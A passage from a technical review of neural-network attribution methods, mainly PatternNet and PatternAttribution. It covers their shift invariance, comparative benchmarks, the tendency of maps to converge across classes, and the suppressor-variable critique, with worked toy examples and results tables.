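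Both fitted patterns scored much higher. They performed about equally well in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-regime pattern did better in the dense layers. The linear pattern's weaker result in the dense layers is odd, because by construction its remainder has no covariance with y on the data used to fit it. Either the pattern fit new images less well, or the read-out was predicting the output after the ReLU, with which the remainder is also correlated in the small example above.

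The other test covered the whole network. The researchers divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the patches by total attribution. Starting with the highest-ranked patch, they replaced one patch at a time with its average colour, and after each step they recorded the probability of the class that the network had originally chosen. After 100 steps, they had replaced about 16 per cent of a 224 × 224 image. They judged an attribution map better if the probability fell faster.

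The two-regime pattern produced by far the fastest fall. Treating everything as signal came next, slightly ahead of the weights. The linear pattern beat only a random order, even though it had been among the best on ρ.

This mismatch makes it difficult to use ρ as a measure of explanation quality. ρ scores one neuron at a time, but an attribution map passes through all 16 layers, and modest errors in each may accumulate. The linear pattern also mixes inputs that activate a neuron with inputs that do not, although only active neurons take part in the backward pass. A linear read-out may not detect this. On a sample image, the linear pattern gave a dense map and had trouble with colour, while the two-regime pattern gave a crisp map.

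The removal test also has the weaknesses common to all such tests, and both tests used only one network, VGG-16. On that network, they support the two-regime pattern over the other three estimators, but most of the evidence for preferring it to the linear pattern comes from the removal test.

### Is PatternAttribution invariant to input shifts?

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans and colleagues describe PatternAttribution as "by construction input invariant", because adding a constant to a variable doesn't change its covariance with other variables. This is exactly right for the linear pattern.

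The two-regime formula is different, as a direct calculation shows. Replacing x by x + m in its numerator gives

E₊[(x + m)y] − E₊[x + m]E[y] = E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y] + m(E₊[y] − E[y])

The last term does not vanish, because the average over active examples is higher than the average over all examples unless the neuron is active on every one. The expression resembles a covariance, but it combines an average of x over the active examples with an average of y over all of them. In the full covariance, an opposite term in the negative part cancels the last term, but matching the parts separately removes this cancellation.

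In the toy case, let y be uniform between −1 and 1 and let the noise have a mean of 1. Over the active examples, y averages ½ and y² averages ⅓, so E₊[xy] is (⅓ + ½, ½), or (5/6, ½). The other term is zero because E[y] = 0. The dot product of E₊[xy] with the weights is 5/6 − ½ = ⅓. Dividing E₊[xy] by ⅓ gives a pattern of (2.5, 1.5), but the correct pattern is (1, 0).

| Mean of the noise | Pattern a₊ | Weight times pattern |
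|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−0.5, −1.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (2.5, 1.5) | (2.5, −1.5) |

Subtracting 1 from both inputs, as in the change of encoding on MNIST, moves the neuron from the middle row to the top row. The distractor input then receives credit greater than the entire output, and the signal input receives negative credit.

This also contradicts *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, which allows the noise in its toy example to have any mean and states that the two-regime pattern solves the example. The pattern does so only if the mean is zero. With a noise mean of 1, the remainder is (ε − 1.5|y|) · (1, 1), which is uncorrelated with y, so the estimator gets a perfect ρ score with the wrong pattern.

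Centring the inputs by subtracting their mean before fitting makes the formula invariant and gives (1, 0) in the toy case. But in the earlier example, where the input was (y, 0) or (0, −y), the formula was correct without centring, and centring changes its answer from (1, 0) to (0.625, −0.375). Replacing E[y] with E₊[y] works in both examples. The numerator is then a true covariance among the active examples, so adding a constant to the inputs doesn't change it. However, the remainder may then reveal whether the neuron fired, which Kindermans and colleagues wanted to avoid.

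Shifting the input changes only the first layer's patterns, since the activations above it are the same in both networks. VGG-16's input images already have the average colour subtracted, so the error in that layer is probably small. But the inputs to deeper layers have passed through ReLUs and cannot be negative, so their means are usually well above zero. The extra term then pulls each pattern towards the layer's average activation, however the pixels are encoded.

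The released software follows the printed formula. The iNNvestigate library contains the reference implementation of both methods, and SignXAI, another explanation toolkit, includes a copy of its pattern-fitting code. For the ReLU option, the code averages x and xy over the active examples and y over all examples, without centring the inputs. It leaves the bias out of y, which doesn't affect the result because a constant added to y cancels out of the formula. The "linear" option uses all examples for every average and is therefore exactly invariant to input shifts. It is the code's default for fitting patterns, although Alber selects the ReLU option in an example of PatternAttribution.

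Refitting the ReLU patterns after a shift should therefore change the map, but the MNIST experiment showed no difference. The researchers may have used linear patterns, centred the inputs, or fitted the patterns once and used them for both networks. The last possibility would fit Kindermans and colleagues' remark that PatternNet depends only on the network's weights and the patterns.

PatternNet is unavailable in version 2.0 of the *innvestigate* library, according to the project description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, so repeating the comparison now would require older software or a copy such as SignXAI's.

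## Did PatternNet and PatternAttribution hold up?

In other researchers' comparisons, PatternAttribution performed about as well as Guided Backprop, one of the methods Kindermans and colleagues had criticised. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) then found the more basic problem that maps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution barely change when the user asks about a different class.

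### Toolkits and early use

Kindermans and colleagues presented the two methods at ICLR. Kindermans then co-authored *iNNvestigate neural networks!* (Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2018), which released the first reference implementation. The software could fit the patterns on ImageNet in under an hour on one GPU, much faster than in the original experiments.

Nearly all the independent evidence on images comes from one network, VGG-16, because the ready-made patterns used in later work are for that network. Alber's 2019 code examples load stored VGG-16 patterns, and other teams got theirs from Kindermans and colleagues or from a PyTorch package. The PyTorch versions of PatternAttribution did not support skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and are used in newer networks such as ResNet-50.

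The pattern idea came from brain imaging, and Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021) applied the deep-network version to brain recordings in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*. They recorded EEG from 88 young people, 40 of them autistic, who were looking at faces showing one of four emotions. A convolutional network trained separately for each participant recognised the emotion with an average accuracy of 93 per cent in the autistic group and 86 per cent in the other. The participants themselves scored 78 and 82 per cent, respectively.

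Mayor-Torres and colleagues compared attribution methods by removing the highest-scoring features, retraining the networks and measuring how much accuracy they lost. Retraining avoids testing a network on altered inputs that it has never seen. No method did best at every level of removal. At one level, removing the features that PatternAttribution scored highest reduced accuracy less than a baseline that removed short stretches of single channels. They recommended SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, mainly because it is the easiest to implement.

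This was not an ideal test of patterns. The team averaged the maps over each group and over the four emotions before choosing what to remove, so it did not test explanations of single predictions. It also whitened the recordings first, a step that normally removes correlations between inputs. Whitening may therefore have left the first layer's patterns little to correct. (The paper's description of the step leaves it unclear how much correlation remained.)

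### Where it ranked on images

In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) used PatternAttribution as one of the baselines for their new method, which adds noise inside the network to find image regions the network doesn't need. They cut each ImageNet validation image into tiles and removed the tiles twice, once in descending order of score and once in ascending order. The degradation score is the area between the two resulting curves of class probability. They also took 11,849 images in which the object's bounding box covers less than a third of the picture, and measured what share of the top-scoring pixels fell inside the box.

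| Method on VGG-16 | Degradation, 8 × 8 tiles | Degradation, 14 × 14 tiles | Share inside box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best version of the new method | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.593 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.399 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.471 | 0.486 | 0.397 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.460 | 0.493 | 0.373 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.440 | 0.457 | 0.404 |
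| SmoothGrad | 0.438 | 0.455 | 0.399 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.396 |
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 |

PatternAttribution does slightly worse than Guided Backprop on the degradation test and slightly better on the bounding-box test. The established methods differ little, except on degradation, where the two Grad-CAM methods have a larger lead over the others. Schulz and colleagues tuned their own method on the degradation test, so its lead there is less impressive than its lead on the bounding-box test.

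The two-regime pattern clearly won in the original tests, but that result evidently did not hold in a wider field. A more direct test would use data in which the informative features are known, as in the XAI-TRIS benchmark. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reports that both pattern methods showed weaknesses on that benchmark.

### Combining patterns with integrated gradients

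PatternAttribution also has the saturation problem that integrated gradients solved. Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, put the levelling-off function and the toy distractor into one network:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − (x₁ − x₂)), with x = z · (1, 0) + ε · (1, 1)

Here z is the signal and ε is the noise. When z exceeds 1, the ReLU is off, so PatternAttribution assigns zero attribution to both inputs even though the output is 1. Integrated gradients assigns attribution to the signal there, but also to the second input, which contains only noise.

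Their hybrid follows the path of integrated gradients and uses PatternAttribution's backward pass at each step. Suppose z = 2. With a reference point of zero, two values of the noise give:

| Noise ε | Input | Integrated gradients | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2.5, 0.5) | (1.25, −0.25) | (1.25, 0) |
| −0.5 | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0) |

The hybrid correctly assigns the noise channel a score of zero. But it multiplies by x₁, which also contains the noise, so the first score moves between 1.25 and 0.75 while the signal and the output stay the same. The scores also no longer add up to the output.

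Schwarzenberg and Castle also repeated the patch-removal test on VGG-16 with all 50,000 validation images. The hybrid produced the steepest fall in confidence of the ten methods tested. PatternAttribution performed as well as Guided Backprop, expected gradients and two versions of SmoothGrad, and all of these did better than plain integrated gradients. Schwarzenberg and Castle caution that the hybrid's lead is definitive only over methods with no settings to tune.

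### Randomising the network

Patch removal tests whether a map finds pixels that matter. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a different test, which starts with a trained network and its map for one image. The weights are replaced with random numbers one layer at a time, from the last layer down to the input, and the map is recomputed after each step. The network's output soon has nothing to do with what it learned, so a map that explains the output should change too.

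Guided Backprop's maps stayed almost the same when the last layers were randomized. Sixt and colleagues later traced part of the original result to a programming error, which had kept these maps identical even when the early layers were random. When they ran the test themselves, the maps were still insensitive to the later layers.

The test is hard to apply to PatternAttribution because its patterns are specific to the trained weights. Schulz and colleagues left the method out because they would have had to estimate new patterns after every step. Sixt and colleagues included it and apparently kept the old patterns, as they report using only one set. This makes the result harder to interpret, but it still counts against the method. Randomizing the weights alone changes what the last layers do in PatternAttribution's backward pass, yet the map stayed nearly the same, apart from a possible change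 of sign.

### How a chain of layers forgets the class

Sixt and colleagues explain this behaviour with linear algebra. For a given image, each layer's backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix (Guided Backprop and DeConvNet also apply a ReLU). The map is the product of all these matrices, applied to a starting vector that selects the class. With two classes, the starting vector is (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B.

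Suppose the product is a matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2). Class A then gets the map (2, 1) and class B gets (4, 2). The second map is twice the first, so they look the same after the usual rescaling for display. A matrix like this has rank 1, meaning all its columns are multiples of a single column, so the input vector can change only the size and sign of the result.

A product of matrices can be close to rank 1 even if none of its factors is. In this example, every layer has the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The last column of the table gives the cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they point the same way.

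| Layers | Map for class A | Map for class B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |
| 4 | (41, 40) | (40, 41) | 0.9997 |

Changing one sign can prevent this. If the rows are (2, −1) and (1, 2), two layers give (3, 4) for class A and (−4, 3) for class B, and the maps stay perpendicular however many layers are added. Sixt and colleagues proved that products of matrices without negative entries approach rank 1 under mild conditions. The result applies to deep Taylor decomposition and the version of LRP that passes on only positive contributions. The ordinary gradient uses weights of both signs and does not converge in this way.

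### Why patterns lean the same way

Patterns can have negative entries, so that theorem does not cover them. The argument for PatternNet instead uses the formula for a pattern, which multiplies a neuron's weights by the covariance matrix of its inputs and rescales the result. Multiplying a vector by a covariance matrix turns it towards the direction in which the data vary most. Power iteration, a standard way to find that direction, repeats this multiplication and rescales each time. Each pattern is the result of one step of power iteration starting from the neuron's weights, so all the patterns in a layer lean towards the same direction.

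As a result, PatternNet can return nearly the same map for two classes whose scores depend on different inputs. One example is a network with three layers of two neurons, where each neuron passes on one input unchanged, so that class A's score is x₁ and class B's is x₂. The inputs are always positive, each has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. In every layer, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have the patterns (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which are the columns of the table's matrix, each divided by 2. For an output of 1, PatternNet returns (1.75, 1.625) for class A and (1.625, 1.75) for class B.

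Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that convergence might even be desirable in PatternNet, if the direction it converges to is the signal. In this example, that direction isn't the signal. The correct pattern for class A's score is (1, 0.5), which PatternNet would return if it used Haufe and colleagues' correction for correlated neurons in the hidden layers. Without the correction, PatternNet repeats the double counting at every layer.

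PatternAttribution multiplies each pattern by the weights, entry by entry. In the copying network, this removes the off-diagonal entries, leaving the maps (1, 0) and (0, 1). PatternAttribution therefore does not converge in every network, and experiments are needed to test whether it converges in a real classifier.

The power-iteration argument also doesn't exactly match the method as published. Sixt and colleagues' derivation averages y over the active examples only, which removes the extra term in the original formula. That term pulls every pattern in a hidden layer towards the layer's average activation, so it probably makes the published method's patterns more alike. However, each neuron is active on different examples and so has its own covariance matrix, which could make the patterns less alike. The extent to which a layer's patterns share a direction therefore has to be measured.

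### What the measurements found

Sixt and colleagues compared the two largest singular values of the VGG-16 pattern matrices. Singular values are the amounts by which a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. The ratio of the largest to the second largest is 3 for the example matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and infinite for a rank-1 matrix. It was above 6 for almost all the VGG-16 pattern matrices. If the main directions of successive layers lined up perfectly, five layers with a ratio of 6 would have a combined ratio of 7,776.

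For PatternAttribution, the leading singular value stood out considerably more in the products of weights and patterns than in the weights alone. The main directions of neighbouring layers also lined up better in some places.

Most of the evidence is experimental. The experiments used VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with 200 validation images. One test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, without changing the network. For the methods that converge, the two maps were almost identical, with a structural similarity very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive-only LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

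Another test replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with random vectors, five per image and 1,000 in all, propagated them back to the input, and measured how similar the results became. All the modified methods except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT reached a median cosine similarity of at least 0.99, although one LRP setting with large negative contributions converged less strongly on VGG-16. PatternNet was among the fastest to converge. PatternAttribution converged more slowly, but still exponentially.

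This last test avoids the problem of outdated patterns because it changes neither the weights nor the patterns. Its result still allows the signal to be stronger in one part of the image than in another, since Sixt and colleagues computed the similarity separately at each position in convolutional layers. In VGG-16, much of that freedom disappears early because the backward pass starts with three dense layers that mix information from the whole image.

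DeepLIFT, which measures how activations differ from those at a reference point, handles positive and negative contributions separately but lets them influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. They suggest that sending negative relevance back through the network might repair other methods.

The case against PatternAttribution is weaker than the case against PatternNet or deep Taylor decomposition. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that PatternAttribution converges, and they say that they observed convergence with only one set of patterns. Each set of patterns is fitted to one network, so the ResNet-50 results probably do not cover the pattern methods. Patterns fitted to another network, or with the corrected formula, might behave differently. But VGG-16 is also the network on which PatternAttribution had its best results, and a map that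 is the same for two classes cannot show a user why the network chose one over the other.

### Passing one test and failing the other

Patch removal doesn't make that comparison, because it uses only the map for the class that the network chose. Most ImageNet photographs are labelled with a single object, so a map that highlights whatever stands out will usually highlight that object, and covering the object will lower the probability. A map can therefore do well on patch removal without using the last layers at all. The bounding-box test has the same limitation.

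The results for Guided Backprop support this explanation. It also ignores the later layers, and it did about as well as PatternAttribution on patch removal. Schulz and colleagues remark that both methods tend to highlight edges, and a patch with many edges is more likely than a patch of sky to contain something the classification depends on.

A photograph of a cat beside a dog would distinguish the two abilities. If the map is the same for both classes, removing its top patches lowers both probabilities, and the map cannot show which patches belong to which animal. Sixt and colleagues think the problem went unnoticed partly because the usual datasets contain so few such pictures. It may not matter much in some applications. They give the example of brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local detail is enough to predict the disease and there is no competing evidence for another class.

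The randomisation test has its own weaknesses. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) cites later work showing that the test's outcome depends on the task and on how the user processes the maps. It also cites Binder and colleagues, who found that randomising from the top down tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so strongly active neurons still contribute strongly. Even a reasonable method should therefore produce maps with some similarity before and after randomisation. This objection does not apply to the comparison between two classes, where only the choice of class is random.

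### Do the maps show information instead of importance?

Zheng and colleagues accept that such maps change little under randomisation, but argue that a map shows the input information the network uses rather than a set of scores. Their theory covers Guided Backprop, the related method RectGrad, positive-only LRP and deep Taylor decomposition. All four drop some backward-pass terms that would make the result less like the layer's input.

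An example with eight neurons shows the mechanism. Their weight vectors have length 1 and point in evenly spaced directions around the circle, at 22.5°, 67.5° and so on. For the input (1, 0), the ReLUs keep only the four vectors on the right-hand side, at ±22.5° and ±67.5°. If the output adds the upper two neurons and subtracts the lower two, the gradient is about (0, 2.6), perpendicular to the input. Guided Backprop drops the two negative terms and returns about (1.3, 1.3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the input. With many neurons and random weights, the remaining vectors cover the input's side evenly, so their sum points along the input. Zheng and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer, and the result explains why maps from an untrained network can still look like the photograph.

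This account explains well why the maps look sensible and survive randomisation, and it also covers Guided Backprop, which the rank-1 argument does not. It is less successful as a defence, because an untrained network has not learned to use anything in the photograph. A map that reproduces the photograph from such a network can't show what the network learned to rely on. A map of what a decision used would have to change when the decision changes.

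The theory also does not cover PatternNet or PatternAttribution, which replace or rescale the weights instead of dropping terms. The suggested reading would suit PatternNet better, since it was always meant to show the part of the input that a neuron detects. PatternAttribution is meant to divide up the output for one class, so defending it this way would mean giving up that purpose.

### The deep Taylor foundation

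Kindermans and colleagues presented PatternAttribution as deep Taylor decomposition with learned root points. Sixt and colleagues suggested re-examining that theory at the end of their 2020 paper, and Sixt and Landgraf did so in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022). They found that deep Taylor decomposition is equivalent to gradient × input if the root points stay constant near the input, and that the theory can be used to justify any explanation if the root points are allowed to vary with the input.

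A single neuron illustrates how much freedom the root point allows. With weights (1, −1) and input (4, 3), the output is 1. Measuring from the root (9, 9) gives scores of −5 and 6, which add up to 1, as completeness requires. Choosing a different root can produce any other pair of scores that adds up to 1.

PatternAttribution's root points vary with the input, so the Taylor framework permits its scores but gives no reason to prefer them to others. The only reason to prefer them is the covariance argument, which is sound for a linear neuron but guarantees nothing about a chain of sixteen layers.

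Sixt and Landgraf also tested the derivation's assumption that the root lies in the region around the input where the network is linear, and in their experiments it did not. Montavon and colleagues had wanted a good root to be an image with the object removed, but an image that different from the original is unlikely to activate the same ReLUs.

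## How many other methods credit features that carry no information?

PatternAttribution's problems in deep networks don't affect the argument behind it, that a model can give large weights to features that carry no information about the answer. Haufe, who led the 2013 work on brain imaging, and several colleagues have since turned this argument into a general test of explanation methods. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven methods that fail the test, including several of the most popular.

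### Blood pressure and age

Statisticians call a feature of this kind a suppressor variable. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is associated with high blood pressure and is equally common at every age. Blood pressure rises with age in healthy people, so the same reading can be normal for an older patient but high for a younger one. A model that predicts the disease from blood pressure will therefore do better if it also has the patient's age, even though age alone does not help predict who is ill.

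Some invented numbers make this concrete. If the normal reading is 95 plus half the patient's age, it is 110 at age 30 and 130 at age 70. A reading of 130 is then 20 points too high for the younger patient and normal for the older one. The model should compute

excess = pressure − 0.5 × age − 95

so age gets a weight of −0.5. A doctor who took this weight as an explanation could conclude that growing older protects against the disease. A doctor who already knew that age was irrelevant could make the opposite mistake and distrust a model that was working correctly. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, warn of this second misreading in particular.

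They also proposed a minimum requirement that would prevent both. If a method marks a feature as important, that feature must be statistically associated with the target, meaning that the probabilities of the possible answers change with the feature's value. With eⱼ for the score of feature xⱼ and y for the target,

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property. It doesn't require a method to credit every feature associated with the target, because a model need not use everything available to it. A method that scored every feature zero would pass. The property allows credit for confounders, which are associated with the target because they influence both it and other features, but rules out credit for suppressors. Whether a good explanation must have this property is a separate question, but researchers can test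 a method for it if they know how the data arose.

### A problem with one useless feature

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores that many methods produce on a problem with only two features. The target y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

x₁ = y + η₁

x₂ = η₂

Here η₁ and η₂ are Gaussian noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. This is the heartbeat example, except that the noise in the two channels is now similar instead of identical.

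The second feature is independent of y, but it helps to estimate the noise in the first. The best guess of η₁ from x₂ is (c·s₁/s₂)·x₂. The best possible classifier subtracts this guess from x₁ and uses the sign of what remains. Scaled to length 1, its weights are

w₁ = α, w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂, where α = (1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²)^(−1/2)

The useless feature therefore gets zero weight only if the two noises are uncorrelated.

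With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the uninformative feature's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative one's. Adding the uninformative feature raises accuracy from about 87 per cent with the first feature alone to 97 per cent with both, although on its own it gives the right answer in only 50 per cent of cases, which is no better than guessing.

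The imbalance can be larger, as in the brain-imaging example, where the useless channel got twice the weight of the useful one. Wilming and colleagues point out that a user therefore can't remove suppressors by keeping only the highest-scoring features.

### Which methods fail, and when

Several methods in their analysis work without access to the network's internals. LIME evaluates the model at random points around the input, fits a simple linear model to the results and reports its weights. Shapley values, which come from game theory, score a feature by how much the output changes when the feature joins a group of other features, averaged over the possible groups. SHAP, a popular approximation, has to fill in the features that are absent from a group. It can average over their values as if all features were independent, or only over values that are plausible given the features in the group.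 A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision.

Take the first set of variances and the input (2, 1), which arises if y = 1 and both noises equal 1. The classifier outputs 0.69, and the formulas give these scores:

| Method | Useful feature | Useless feature | The useless feature scores zero if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, DeConvNet, Guided Backprop | 0.70 | −0.71 | c = 0 |
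| LIME (up to a common factor) | 0.70 | −0.71 | c = 0 |
| Basic LRP rule | 1.41 | −0.71 | c = 0 or x₂ = 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 1.41 | −0.71 | c = 0 or x₂ = 0 |
| SHAP, features treated as independent | 1.41 | −0.71 | c = 0 or x₂ is at its average |
| SHAP, correlations included | 0.82 | −0.13 | c = 0 or x₂ is what x₁ would predict |
| Counterfactual (change needed) | −0.49 | +0.49 | c = 0 |
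| PatternAttribution | 0.69 | 0 | always |

Integrated gradients gives the useless feature a nonzero score unless x₂ equals its reference value, so no fixed reference point solves the problem, as in the toy case from 2017. The paper's formula has squared inputs, which can't be right for a linear model, but the paper's conclusion holds. Deep Taylor decomposition passes or fails depending on its root point, and PatternAttribution is the version that passes.

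Of the methods that fail, the correlation-aware form of SHAP comes closest to passing. Its score for the useless feature, x₂, is half of w₂ times the difference between x₂ and its expected value given x₁. In the example, x₁ = 2, so the expected value of x₂ is about 0.64, while the actual value is 1. This difference carries information about the noise in x₁, so the method gives x₂ some credit.

The remaining entries on the list of eleven concern the model as a whole. A partial dependence plot shows the average output as one feature varies and the others keep their usual distribution. For x₂ it is a straight line with a slope of −0.71. Pixel flipping and permutation importance measure how much removing or shuffling a feature worsens the model's performance.

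Wilming and colleagues found four approaches besides PatternAttribution and PatternNet that give the useless feature exactly zero. One is the weight-to-pattern conversion from brain imaging, which multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix. For x₂ this gives

c·s₁s₂·w₁ + s₂²·w₂ ≈ 0.36 − 0.36 = 0

Another is the marginal plot, which shows the model's average output among cases that share a value of one feature. Cases with a high x₂ also tend to have a high x₁, and the two contributions cancel on average, so the plot for x₂ is flat. The feature importance ranking measure, or FIRM, summarises how much that average varies, so its value for x₂ is zero. The fourth is a Shapley value that divides up the model's goodness of fit instead of its output. It passes only if the user computes it from a single model. If the user trains a new model for each group of features, the suppressor gets credit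 because adding it improves the fit.

All the approaches that pass use the correlations in the training data, while most of those that fail use only the model and the input. Access to the data does not guarantee that a method passes, however, since the correlation-aware form of SHAP has it and still fails.

The derivation depends on a feature that is perfectly independent of the target, which Wilming and colleagues don't expect of real suppressors. Suppose that x₂ also contains a tenth of the signal. The best classifier barely changes, with the ratio of the second weight to the first going from −1.01 to −0.95. But x₂ is now associated with the target, and the statistical association property restricts scores only for features with no association, so x₂ can receive any score, including a large negative one.

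### Eight-by-eight images

The linear benchmark from 2022 tests the same idea on two classes of 8 × 8 images. It uses the layout of the 64-channel simulation from brain imaging, with the signal in the two left corners and the distractor in the two upper corners. Correlated noise covers the whole image. Because the right half of the image contains no signal, any score in that half of an attribution map is a false positive.

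Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. At the highest strength, the signal made up 8 per cent of the mixture and the distractor and noise 46 per cent each, but the classifiers were almost always right. They judged each attribution map mainly by the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel has a larger absolute score than a randomly chosen uninformative one. This probability is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect map.

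| Methods | Result at the higher signal strengths |
|---|---|
| Weight-to-pattern conversion, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | close to 1 at the highest strength |
| SHAP, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition | moderate |
| LIME and two permutation methods | level off at about 0.6 |

The methods in the bottom row hardly improved as the signal grew stronger and the classifiers approached perfect accuracy. The permutation methods and LRP even gave the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, more importance than the lower left corner, where the signal is clean.

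In a harder version, the signal appeared only in the upper left corner, underneath the distractor. The classifier then had to rely more on the upper right corner to remove the distractor. For the methods that wrongly credit suppressors, a considerably smaller share of the top-scoring pixels was informative. PatternNet and PatternAttribution still did best on single images, although PatternAttribution's results varied a lot on one measure.

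These near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The benchmark counts a pixel as informative if it covaries with the class, and the pattern methods estimate a covariance of almost the same kind, so they are almost certain to score well on a linear problem with enough data. The linear classifier also has no hidden layers, so the benchmark doesn't test for the failure later found in PatternNet and PatternAttribution, whose attributions stopped depending on the class when computed through a chain of layers. Müller, who co-created the two methods, also co-authored the benchmark.

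Wilming and colleagues noticed that the maps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution for single images closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the images they were meant to explain. This does no harm here, because the signal was always in the same place, but it could be a problem where the signal moves. They also write that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors matter in practice, and they don't claim that their numbers apply elsewhere.

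### Suppressors in non-linear models

Suppressors also mislead explanations of non-linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* has an example with two independent signals s and t and a distractor d:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = t − d

x₃ = d

The class depends on whether s and t have the same sign, so an ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s·t. Up to a common factor, the gradient of this function is (t, s, s − t), so the useless third feature's score is the difference between the two signals. If s = 2 and t = −1, the scores are −1, 2 and 3. The useless feature gets the largest score in absolute value whenever the signals have opposite signs, which is half the time. In a simulation with 2,500 cases, LIME and a version of SHAP also gave it substantial importance.

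In this example, each of x₁ and x₂ is independent of the class on its own, because only the combination of the two signals matters. Taken literally, the association requirement would forbid crediting any of the three features. A non-linear benchmark therefore needs a broader definition of which features carry information.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built such a benchmark from tetrominoes, the four-square shapes of the game Tetris. The informative pixels are those that the shapes cover. There are four classification problems:

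- In the linear problem, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right.
- In the multiplicative problem, the shapes scale the background instead of adding to it.
- In the XOR problem, both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.
- In the moving problem, the shapes appear at random positions, turned by multiples of 90 degrees.

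Each problem comes with three kinds of background: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the pixels around a shape contain some of the same noise as the pixels under it. The surrounding pixels become suppressors, because a network can use them to estimate and subtract that noise.

Clark and colleagues compared 16 explanation methods with random maps and two edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters. The Sobel filter responds to steep changes in brightness, and the Laplace filter compares each pixel with its neighbours. Neither filter uses the network. The popular explanation methods often did no better than these baselines.

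PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear and XOR problems and badly when the shapes moved. In the first two problems, the shapes stay in the same places, so a pattern averaged over the training data can match them. If a shape can appear anywhere, the average spreads over the whole image. This probably explains the difference, at least for a fully connected network, and it fits the earlier observation that the maps hardly depend on the individual image.

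On moving shapes with smoothed noise, the Laplace filter, an edge detector, beat nearly every explanation method. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* describes a version of this benchmark in which the noise varies over about ten pixels and the edges of the shapes over one or two. The shapes are therefore the only sharp things in the picture, and an edge detector finds them easily. The paper retested several common methods, after tuning those with adjustable settings, and edge detectors were competitive only in this case.

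They also did worse on more realistic images. The same researchers took brain scans of healthy adults and added three to five artificial lesions to each. A convolutional network had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones, and it was right more than 90 per cent of the time. The first column of numbers shows the average distance the scores would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the greatest distance between two pixels.

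| Method | Distance from the lesions | Share of the scores on lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 10.6% |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 10.2% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.103 | 10.3% |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 6.7% |
| Guided Backprop | 0.124 | 6.7% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 4.4% |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 5.0% |
| LIME, scoring patches of pixels | 0.171 | 2.9% |

Brain images contain many edges unrelated to lesions, so the filters lose their advantage. Unlike the filters, the gradient-based methods use the network, which helps them here, but even the best of them puts almost 90 per cent of its scores outside the lesions. Suppressors may not account for all of that, because the lesions are small and a little noise in every other pixel adds up.

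### Why removal tests miss the problem

Removal-based faithfulness tests do not detect this problem. Deleting a suppressor makes the model perform worse because the noise it had been cancelling comes back.

The two-feature classifier with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 shows by how much:

| Change | Mean squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 97% |
| Remove the useless feature | 0.48 | 87% |
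| Shuffle the useless feature | 0.74 | 81% |
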